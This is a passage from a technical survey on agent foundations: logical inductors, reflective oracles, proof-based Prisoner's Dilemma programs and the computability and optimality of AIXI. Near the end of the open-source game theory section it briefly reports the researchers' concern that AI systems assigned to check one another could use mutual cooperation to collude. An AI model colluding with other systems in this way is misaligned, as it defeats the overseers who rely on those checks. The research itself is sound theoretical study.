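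Commenters on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out how weak the protection can be. The weights in $\mu$ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 1%. For all the others, the limits still allow swings from below 1% to nearly 100% or back, although convergence means large swings must eventually stop. The reasoner also never learns that someone is trolling it, so even after a thousand proofs selected to count against $x$, it expects the next announcement to be an ordinary random draw. One commenter called this way of avoiding trolls "a bit cheaty". Eisenstat's reasoner does not learn from patterns in what it is shown, an ability that a good mathematical reasoner would need.

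### Generalizing from examples

The upper limit on belief also stops Eisenstat's reasoner from becoming certain of a statement that nobody ever proves. One example is the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which means that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove this for each number separately but, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, not for all numbers at once. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner should approach certainty in such a general statement as it sees more and more instances.

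Will Sawin and Demski proved at a MIRI workshop in July 2013 that, under some plausible conditions, computable reasoners with this ability must end up strongly disbelieving some true statements. MIRI's *New report* (2014) gives their result in terms of two kinds of statement. A $\Pi_1$ statement has the form "for every $n$, a checkable condition holds", such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A $\Pi_2$ statement has the form "for every $n$ there is an $m$ such that a checkable condition holds", such as "beyond every number there are two primes that differ by 2". If a reasoner's computable beliefs converge, satisfy some plausible coherence conditions and approach certainty in every true $\Pi_1$ statement, then its beliefs in some true $\Pi_2$ statements must end up arbitrarily close to 0.

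The idea of limit computability from the first section explains why:

1. If a $\Pi_2$ statement is false, there is some $n$ for which no $m$ works. That no $m$ works for this $n$ is a true $\Pi_1$ statement, so the reasoner approaches certainty in it, and its belief in the $\Pi_2$ statement goes to 0.
2. Suppose that belief in every *true* $\Pi_2$ statement ended at 1% or more. We could then guess whether any $\Pi_2$ statement is true by checking whether its current probability is above 0.5%, and our guesses would always settle on the right answer.
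3. But the truth of $\Pi_2$ statements is not limit computable, so no program can produce such guesses. Belief in some true $\Pi_2$ statement must therefore end below 1%, and the same argument works for any other threshold.

A reasoner that generalizes in Gaifman's way will therefore strongly disbelieve some truths, no matter how many proofs it sees. The alternative is to remain less than certain of some true generalizations, as Eisenstat's reasoner does.

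### Prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and his coauthors also gave up Gaifman's requirement, but their reasoner learns from patterns. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Each day the reasoner publishes prices, and a slow *deductive process* adds theorems to a public list.

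The traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who violates them bets that are certain to lose money. Applied to mathematics, this demands logical omniscience, because the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that you don't. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the bookmaker with a trader that must compute its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The trader's net worth on any day is calculated under every assignment of true and false that the theorems listed so far do not rule out by truth tables. A trader *exploits* the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

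For instance, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk money only until the theorem appeared on the list, and after that it would gain 50 cents a day indefinitely.

Trolling fails for a similar reason. Suppose the price of $x$ kept falling below 10 cents and rising above 90 cents. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below 10 cents and sell it above 90, making at least 80 cents per swing while never holding more than one share. Its profits would grow without limit, so the prices of a logical inductor cannot behave this way. The full proof covers swings of any size, so every price converges. It also holds for any computable deductive process, including one that lists theorems in a misleading order.

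Garrabrant and his coauthors proved that a program can produce such prices. Their program combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and each day sets prices at which the supertrader has essentially no reason to trade. Self-reference could make this impossible. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise would trade at every price. The definition therefore requires trades to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

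Unlike Eisenstat's reasoner, a logical inductor learns to predict theorems before anyone proves them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input $n$ proves that its output for $n$ is one of these numbers, though this may take far longer than $n$ days. Even so, the probability that the inductor gives this statement on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If the distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the inductor also learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

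A logical inductor does not do exact Bayesian updating. When a theorem appears, its new probabilities need not be the old ones conditioned on that theorem, and on any given day they may be incoherent. On day 17, for example, it might give "$A$ and $B$" a probability of 12% and $B$ alone a probability of 1%. It also stays less than certain of every statement that has no proof, including the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

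A logical inductor's guarantees concern only the long run. A troll can't keep its beliefs swinging forever, but the definition doesn't rule out misleading it on the day it has to make an important decision. Setting all its prices on day 23 to zero, for example, would leave it a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from a single bad day. Garrabrant and his coauthors call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and it does not choose which questions to think about.

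Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, address the corresponding assumption in theories of choice, that an agent can carry out every computation relevant to a decision. In games between programs that can read each other's code, those computations include predicting the other player. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that such a program could use logical induction to estimate, before it has found a proof, whether an unfamiliar opponent will cooperate.

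## Can agents model one another without infinite regress?

Predicting an opponent is harder when the opponent is also trying to predict you. Its next move depends on what it expects of you, which depends on what it thinks you expect of it, and so on. This regress led to two informal claims. The first is that agents that learn about each other cannot all hold beliefs that include the truth, because each would have to out-reason the others. The second is that programs that read each other's code cannot cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma unless they are copies or simulate each other forever. Researchers overturned the general form of both claims by finding a fixed point, a self-consistent set of beliefs or actions, so that agents don't have to work through each level of prediction in turn.

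### A grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player starts with a prior over the strategies the others might use, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than ε this way. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium if every prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

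The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because the players' strategies are themselves best responses to their beliefs. If each player thinks the others draw their strategies from some class, the best response to that belief has to be in the class too. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class that works for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of this game, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who expects such an opponent will cooperate until a defection looks imminent and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's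 last move, the best response may fall outside the class.

Large classes usually fail because a Bayesian agent, such as AIXI, tends to need more computing power than what it predicts. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class that avoids this.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that four reasonable-sounding requirements on a class conflict. His theorem covers repeated games such as matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, one wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate the requirements as follows:

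- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming the actions, do not lead out of the class.
- Purity: for every randomized strategy, the class has a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomized strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player has a nearly best response within the class.

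Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, illustrate the difficulty with two short-sighted players who each believe the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability. Each player's estimate almost never makes heads and tails equally good, so each shows heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. Neither shows heads with a fixed probability, which is the only behavior the other's beliefs allow for.

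Foster and Young's own theorem makes no assumption about the players' priors. In their version of matching pennies the prizes are snacks, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. Nature draws these tastes once, independently, from a continuous range. For short-sighted players, the argument has three steps:

1. Suppose A, who wants to match, is certain to show tails. If B predicts well, B is certain to show heads. If A predicts that, A should switch to heads. Every pair of certain moves unravels in this way, so if both players predict well, at least one of them must be randomizing.
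2. A rational player randomizes only when both actions have exactly the same expected value. If B expects heads with probability 0.127, for instance, B's tastes have to balance the snacks exactly at that number.
3. B's forecast depends on the rounds played so far, and only finitely many records of a given length are possible. Tastes drawn from a continuous range will, with probability 1, fail to satisfy any of the resulting equations.

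So in every round at least one player predicts badly. The full theorem extends the conflict to patient players and to any learning rule. Foster and Young wrote in their preprint that someone predicts badly in "almost every time period". The published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* has the weaker "a positive fraction of the time", which still means the players never learn.

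### An oracle that may toss a coin

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gets around these theorems by giving programs that can toss coins access to a hypothetical oracle. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "does program $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ may consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

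Suppose a program asks an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer yes, making $q=1$ and $1-q=0$. If $1-q$ were below ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, making $q=0$ and $1-q=1$. The only consistent value is $q=\tfrac12$, which is allowed because the oracle may answer randomly when the probability is exactly ½. Fallenstein and coauthors proved that an oracle can answer consistently about all programs at once. When a program might run forever, the oracle treats the probability that it never halts as if it belonged to actual outputs.

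Leike and colleagues took the class of all strategies that a program with access to one such oracle can carry out. It includes every computable strategy. It also includes a weighted mixture of all its own members, so a player's uncertainty about an opponent is itself a strategy in the class. What remains is to show that the class includes best responses. Suppose the expected values of two actions are $V_\alpha$ and $V_\beta$, both between 0 and 1. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

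$$\tfrac12\,(V_\alpha-V_\beta+1),$$

which is above ½ exactly when $\alpha$ is better. It then asks the oracle whether the probability exceeds ½, and takes $\alpha$ if the answer is yes and $\beta$ if it is no. An ordinary program can calculate both values more and more accurately, but it may never find out whether they are equal. The oracle always answers, and in a tie a random answer does no harm. In matching pennies, those random answers supply the randomizing that equilibrium requires.

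Leike and colleagues also proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm guesses approximate answers to the first $k$ questions, checks them by running the programs for $k$ steps, and revises its guesses whenever it gets stuck. It revises each guess only finitely often, so the guesses converge. A reflective oracle is weaker than a device that solves the halting problem, because some of its answers are random and give too little information to determine whether every program halts.

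### What the players still have to share

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads, so one wins two thirds of the rounds and the other wins one third. Either could do better, but both have dogmatic priors of the kind described in the first section and expect disaster if they try anything else. *Thompson sampling* solves this problem by having the agent draw one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, act as if it were true for a while, and then draw again. This makes the agent explore enough that, in any computable game, the probability that it plays within ε of a best response tends to 1.

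The 2016 paper focused on unknown games and treated Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game, as an immediate consequence. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of its three authors, found that it "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" this part. They supply the missing strategy. For each strategy in the class, it gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability assigned by that member of the class. In any computable repeated game, if every player best-responds to the belief that the others are using this strategy, Kalai and Lehrer's condition holds and play converges as they described.

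This does not contradict the negative theorems. The oracle's class violates Nachbar's purity requirement because it includes a contrary strategy that works through a numbered list of all programs. In round $t$, this strategy asks the oracle what program number $t$ would do, and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, say at number 50, so in round 50 it takes an action that the contrary strategy never takes. Foster and Young's theorem covers payoffs drawn from a continuous range, while the new result covers only computable payoffs. There are only countably many computable numbers, so a continuous draw lands on one with probability zero.

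The oracle can also make the two actions tie exactly, which Foster and Young had good reason to think would never happen. It does so by adjusting the players' beliefs, using its freedom to fill in the behavior of programs that run forever. This works only if all the players consult the same oracle, and reflective oracles differ so much that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with one of them. Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify for real players, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. By the standard used here, the claim that mutual learners cannot all have a grain of truth is qualified, because it fails for players with a common reflective oracle, while Nachbar's and Foster and Young's versions hold under their own conditions.

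*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. A world with two similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so a prior that favors simplicity leads such an agent to treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma against its twin, it cooperates because its cooperation is evidence that the twin is cooperating too. With a grain of truth, these agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs about itself and the others. But cooperation with the twin depends on evidential decision theory, on which an agent picks the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. An agent that counts only what its choice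 causes would defect.

### Cooperation by proof

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate without evidential reasoning. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other program and then makes a single move. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1.

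The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but an extra space in one would make both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

One way to stop the simulation, as Levine explains, is to give each program a small probability of acting without simulating anything. Suppose each program cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise copies its simulated opponent. Two such programs will go through about 100 levels of simulation on average before one cooperates outright, and every level above then copies that move.

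Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and four colleagues defined FairBot in 2014 as a program that cooperates exactly if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot needs neither copying nor simulation. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will, which might seem to lead both to defect. Let $P$ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate, and let $\Box P$ again mean that $P$ is provable, here in Peano arithmetic.

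1. If there is a proof of $P$, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself.
2. Peano arithmetic can establish step 1 by examining the two programs, so it proves $\Box P\to P$.
3. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves $P$.
4. So the proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The theorem that stopped a proof-based agent from approving its successor also makes these two programs cooperate. The argument requires only that each program search for a proof about the other's behavior, so their code does not have to match. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about what programs do, FairBot also cannot be exploited, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

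This refutes the claim that such programs need copying or endless simulation. Cooperation still isn't inevitable, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

### A limit on the search

Against a program that always defects, FairBot searches forever for a proof that does not exist. Andrew Critch's version, published in 2019, stops after checking every proof of at most $k$ symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

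With a limit, cooperation looks even less likely. DupocBot has to find a proof of at most $k$ symbols about the result of searching through all proofs of at most $k$ symbols. Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that covers this case. Write $\Box_k P$ for "$P$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols", and let $P(k)$ be a statement that depends on $k$. If the system proves that

$$\Box_k P(k)\to P(k)\quad\text{for every } k \text{ above some } k_1,$$

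then there is a threshold $k_2$ such that for every $k$ above it, $P(k)$ really has a proof of at most $k$ symbols. If $P(k)$ is the statement that two DupocBots with limit $k$ cooperate, the condition holds for the same reason as in step 1 above. So they cooperate whenever $k$ is large enough.

The proof fits within the limit because it refers to the search without carrying it out, and writing down the number $k$ takes only about $\log k$ symbols. The parts of the argument that deal with checking proofs therefore grow as a power of $\log k$, while the limit grows as $k$.

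Critch's derivation assumed that a proof of length $\ell$ can be verified inside the system by a second proof whose length is proportional to $\ell$. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove that, in the system they use, the second proof is no longer than a polynomial in $\ell$ of degree 16. This is enough because any fixed power of $\log k$ eventually falls below $k$, although $(\log_2 k)^{16}$ does not stay below $k$ until $k$ passes about $2^{109}$. The polynomial is only an upper bound, so the budget DupocBot needs could be far smaller. Nobody has calculated it, and Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

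### DupocBot against its mirror image

In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell listed matches whose outcomes they could not determine. One was DupocBot against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most $k$ symbols that its opponent defects. Whether a proof fits within $k$ symbols depends on the proof system, which the 2022 paper left unspecified, so Duclaux and colleagues began by choosing one. They added two constants to Peano arithmetic, $c_C$ for cooperation and $c_D$ for defection. The only new axiom is that one of these constants is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which.

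Nothing in the axioms distinguishes the constants for cooperation and defection, so exchanging them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging them in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa. If we exchange them throughout the match, each proof search still succeeds or fails as before, but each program's move is reversed. CupodBot must therefore do the opposite of what DupocBot does. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

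This holds for every $k$. It also means that DupocBot fails to find a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, even though CupodBot does. Duclaux and colleagues settle the match only for their own system, where they state the new axiom in both orders so that the exchange doesn't change proof lengths.

They also corrected a published example involving DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and coauthors had stated that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. But an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem the proof exists for large $k$. DIMCID then defects against every opponent, which shows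 that self-fulfilling proofs can produce defection as well as cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues checked all these results in Lean. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, while the authors designed the definitions and the statements to prove. The polynomial bound that replaced Critch's assumption takes up about 96,000 of those lines. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the proofs use needs to examine only ten definitions.

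### Proving that a search failed

Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed. When a search finds a proof, other programs can use it, but when it finds none, a program that depends on that result must find a separate proof of the failure, which may be longer than the limit.

The consequences of a failed proof search sometimes have no proof within the search's own length limit. One example is a program that searches for a proof of at most $k$ symbols that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do. So the search fails and the program defects. Any proof that it defects must therefore be longer than $k$ symbols, because the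 search would have found a shorter one.

CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot, it finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove within $k$ symbols that CupodTrollBot's search of the same size fails. If it can't, it defects and gains 3, while CupodTrollBot loses 1.

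If DupocBot could find a short enough proof against CupodTrollBot, that would settle an open question in mathematical logic. Peano arithmetic can prove, for any particular $n$, that no proof of at most $n$ symbols ends in a contradiction, since this is a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that for systems like this one, the proof needs at least $n^{\epsilon}$ symbols for some $\epsilon$ above 0. It is unknown whether about $n$ symbols are enough, and DupocBot's proof would show that they are. Duclaux and colleagues report all nine matches assuming that no such proof is short enough, and repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption.

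### How much of the code must be readable?

Even a program with unlimited computation has to know which program it is proving things about. Duclaux and colleagues study players who see only a signal about the opposing program. They prove that if both players can always change what their program does without changing the signal the other receives, deterministic equilibria have the same outcomes as in the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. If the opponent were cooperating, a player could switch to a program that defects against it but produces the same signal, and so gain by defecting without losing the opponent's cooperation.

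Experiments with eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, tested cases between full secrecy and full access. Transparency was measured as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Each program cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents with which it would cooperate under full access. When the required probability is 0.8 and the signal reflects how programs behave, no fully cooperative equilibrium exists at a transparency of 0.47, but one does at 0.48. In simulations where more successful programs became more common, every population at or above the transparency threshold ended up cooperating fully. If the required probability is 1, the threshold is full transparency.

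These figures assume that the missing proofs of failure don't fit. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there isn't a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues think such cooperation could be dangerous, because AI systems assigned to check one another could use it to collude.

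## AIXI: how uncomputable it is, and whether it fails inside its own world

AIXI needs more computing power than any environment it considers, which is why the agents in the previous section needed a reflective oracle to model one another. Two informal claims come from this mismatch. The milder one is that AIXI is uncomputable. The stronger one is that a physical AIXI would not understand that it was part of the world, and would eventually drop an anvil on its head to see what happened.

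### Levels of uncomputability

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. The *arithmetical hierarchy* ranks them by how many alternating uses of "there exists" and "for all" we need before a condition that a program can check. A $\Sigma_n$ problem can be stated with $n$ of these, starting with "there exists", and a $\Pi_n$ problem with $n$ starting with "for all". A problem is $\Delta_n$ if we can state it both ways.

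| Level | What it takes to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$ (computable) | A program that always finishes | Is this number prime? |
| $\Sigma_1$ | A search that ends if the answer is yes | Does this program ever halt? |
| $\Delta_2$ (limit computable) | A program whose guesses converge | Does program A halt while program B runs forever? |
| $\Pi_2$ | An endless series of such searches, all successful | Does this program halt on every input? |
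| $\Delta_3$ | Converging guesses, with an oracle for the halting problem | Does A halt on every input while B does not? |
| $\Delta_4$ | Converging guesses, with an oracle for $\Pi_2$ questions | Does A halt on all but finitely many inputs while B does not? |

In the $\Delta_2$ example, a program can guess "no", switch to "yes" if A halts, and switch back if B halts too, so it changes its guess at most twice. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that an ordinary computer cannot approach anything above this level. A problem is *$\Pi_2$-hard* if a program given its answers could solve every $\Pi_2$ problem, and hardness for the other levels is defined the same way.

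### Where AIXI belongs

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine it uses to measure the length of programs. The proof is a relative of Turing's argument about halting:

1. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions.
2. A second program could then run the first and act as an environment. It gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation.
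3. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight $w$ from the start. The environment predicts everything correctly, so its weight never falls below $w$.
4. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the value it expects from carrying on falls toward 0.
5. Once that value is below $w$, deviating looks better, because it pays 1 forever in an environment with a weight of at least $w$. AIXI therefore does something AIXI would not do, which is a contradiction.

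A program that tries to approximate AIXI can estimate the value of each action, and its estimates will converge. But if the estimates for two actions both stay near 0.7, the program cannot determine whether the true values are equal or differ by an amount too small to detect yet, so its choice may switch back and forth forever. Either action would be optimal in a tie, but, as Leike and Hutter write, "determining whether such a tie exists is difficult". With a halting oracle, the program can make its choice converge, so AIXI is at most $\Delta_3$ in the arithmetical hierarchy.

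Deciding whether two actions are tied can be as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input. Imagine worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where world $i$ has probability $2^{-i-1}$. In each world, action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1 forever. Action $\alpha$ runs the program on input $i$ and gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts. If it does not halt, the world never produces another observation. The two actions are equally good exactly when the program halts on every input, so if an optimal agent picks $\alpha$ in a tie, its choice shows whether the program does so. Leike and Hutter combine all such questions into one environment, which makes optimal action in it $\Pi_2$-hard.

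An agent can be limit computable if it accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. In the same example, if the program fails only on input 40, $\alpha$ is worse than $\beta$ by less than a trillionth, and the agent does not need to detect this difference. It can estimate each action's value to within $\varepsilon/2$, round the estimates to a grid, and take the action with the highest rounded estimate.

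| Agent | Exactly the best action | Within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never stops | Limit computable | Computable |
| Knows its environment, which may stop | At most $\Delta_3$, and $\Pi_2$-hard in one environment | Limit computable, and $\Sigma_1$-hard in one environment |
| AIXI | At most $\Delta_3$, never computable, and $\Sigma_1$-hard for one universal machine | Limit computable, and $\Sigma_1$-hard for one universal machine |
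| AIXI by an older definition | At most $\Delta_4$, and $\Pi_2$-hard | At most $\Delta_3$, and $\Pi_2$-hard |

The older definition, from Hutter's 2005 book, uses the reward collected up to some distant step, counts only the futures in which the environment is still running at that step, and then moves the step ever further away. Leike and Hutter show that this does not maximize expected reward. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, while another gives a tiny reward, after which the environment runs forever with no further reward. An agent following the older definition takes the tiny reward, because it ignores every future that ends. The newer definition counts rewards as they arrive and makes the agent easier to compute.

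According to the paper's abstract, AIXI is not limit computable, but the bounds in the table establish this only for the older definition and for the specially built environment. The $\Pi_2$ bounds in those two cases rule out limit computability. For AIXI by the newer definition, the lower bound is only $\Sigma_1$-hardness, which a limit-computable agent could satisfy. Hutter's description of AIXI as "only limit-computable", quoted in the first section, can be relied on only for the version with a margin.

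*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* argues that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because such an agent has an *anytime algorithm*, which can be stopped at any point to give a provisional answer that is right if it has run long enough. If an ideal is not limit computable, no program's guesses converge to it. Even when an ideal is limit computable, there may be no way to compute how long to wait. A program that could do so would make the problem computable, so no such program exists in the $\Sigma_1$-hard cases.

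The claim that AIXI is uncomputable is confirmed. The stronger claim, that nobody could even approximate it, is true under the older definition. Under the newer definition, it is false if we accept a small loss of value, and unsettled if the agent must choose exactly the best action.

### How good is AIXI?

The claim that AIXI is the best possible agent held up less well. Hutter's proofs that AIXI is Pareto optimal and gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence had seemed to support it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that these results establish little.

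AIXI and the intelligence measure each depend on a choice of universal machine, which is like a choice of programming language. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, so the choice changes how much weight each environment gets. This hardly matters for pure prediction, where switching machines adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of errors, because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. But AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad initial belief about the other actions can last forever.

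The dogmatic prior from the first section exploits this. Take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and let $\xi$ be AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments. Define a new environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows the policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. Now mix the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal prior, since every computable environment keeps some weight. While the agent follows the policy, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so no evidence can shift their relative weights. The agent therefore always expects deviating to earn at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is about 0.0099, so the agent keeps doing nothing as long as it expects that to earn more than 0.01.

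It follows that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when we measure its intelligence with another, a corollary Leike and Hutter title "Some AIXIs are Stupid". Conversely, for some machine, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. If the agent has a finite lifetime, all policies are equally good for some machine. However, that machine's shortest program is longer than the agent's life, and they concede that this is unnatural.

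As the first section noted, every policy is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality does not single out AIXI on any machine. Any rival to a given policy must act differently from it after some history. A computable environment can produce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the original policy does and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot do at least as well as the original policy in every environment.

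Hutter's theorems remain true, but the informal claim that they make AIXI the best agent for any choice of universal machine is refuted. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory". A natural choice of machine would help, but they see no accepted way to pick one. Extra exploration also helps, because the agent then tries actions that look bad under its prior. In their later paper on computability, Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computable agent that explores in this way. Its value, averaged over time, converges to the best possible value in every computable environment.

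### The anvil

AIXI chooses actions and receives observations, but none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI itself. Under every hypothesis, it can keep acting whatever happens to the objects in that world. According to the anvil argument, a curious AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on the computer that runs it.

On LessWrong in 2014, Nate Soares considered installing AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that limits the length and running time of its programs, in a robot. If its output goes to the motors, it cannot rewrite its own code, so it loses games in which rewriting is the winning move. If its output goes to the memory holding its code, it may replace itself with something useless at the first step, and the theorems about AIXI no longer apply. Soares added that such an agent would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its reasoning code, because it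 assumes it will keep reasoning as before. One reader suggested running AIXItl on a virtual machine that executes each program AIXItl writes and then restores AIXItl from a backup. That would let it reprogram the robot, but it still would not understand that it could die.

Paul Christiano had already predicted a stranger failure in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. Suppose an approximate AIXI runs in an indestructible box with one wire in and one wire out, and has learned the laws of physics. It can explain its inputs in two ways:

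- In Model 1, its chosen outputs appear on the output wire, and physics does the rest.
- In Model 2, physics does everything, including producing the signals on the output wire, and the agent's choices are ignored.

Both models fit all the data. Model 1 also has to specify where the choices enter the physical world, which Christiano generously estimated would take 10,000 bits. Model 2 therefore gets about $2^{10{,}000}$ times as much weight. But in Model 2 the agent's actions make no difference, so Model 2 gives no reason to choose one action over another. The agent's choice therefore depends on odd hypotheses that are simpler than Model 1, such as that a particular string of 19 bits triggers a huge reward. The agent tries that string, then another, and behaves erratically.

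One commenter replied that every model in which a string adds reward has an equally simple counterpart in which it subtracts the same amount, so the odd models should cancel out. Christiano had considered such cancellation in the post and thought it "outlandishly unlikely". Another objection was that AIXI cannot simulate itself and so could never confirm Model 2. Christiano answered that people cannot simulate themselves either, yet they come to believe that physics produces their behavior.

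Much later in the same discussion, the AIXI researcher Cole Wyeth pointed out that the programs in AIXI's formula receive its actions as input, so they don't have to explain them. The argument therefore applies mainly to variants that do have to explain their own actions, or to an AIXI whose actions can be corrupted. Wyeth also thought that a model in which actions have no effect should drop out of the comparison.

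Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. He argues that people long believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. The obvious reply is that pain protects people, since those who cannot feel it injure themselves badly. Designers could give a robot a similar signal by lowering its reward whenever its body is in danger, without giving it a description of its body.

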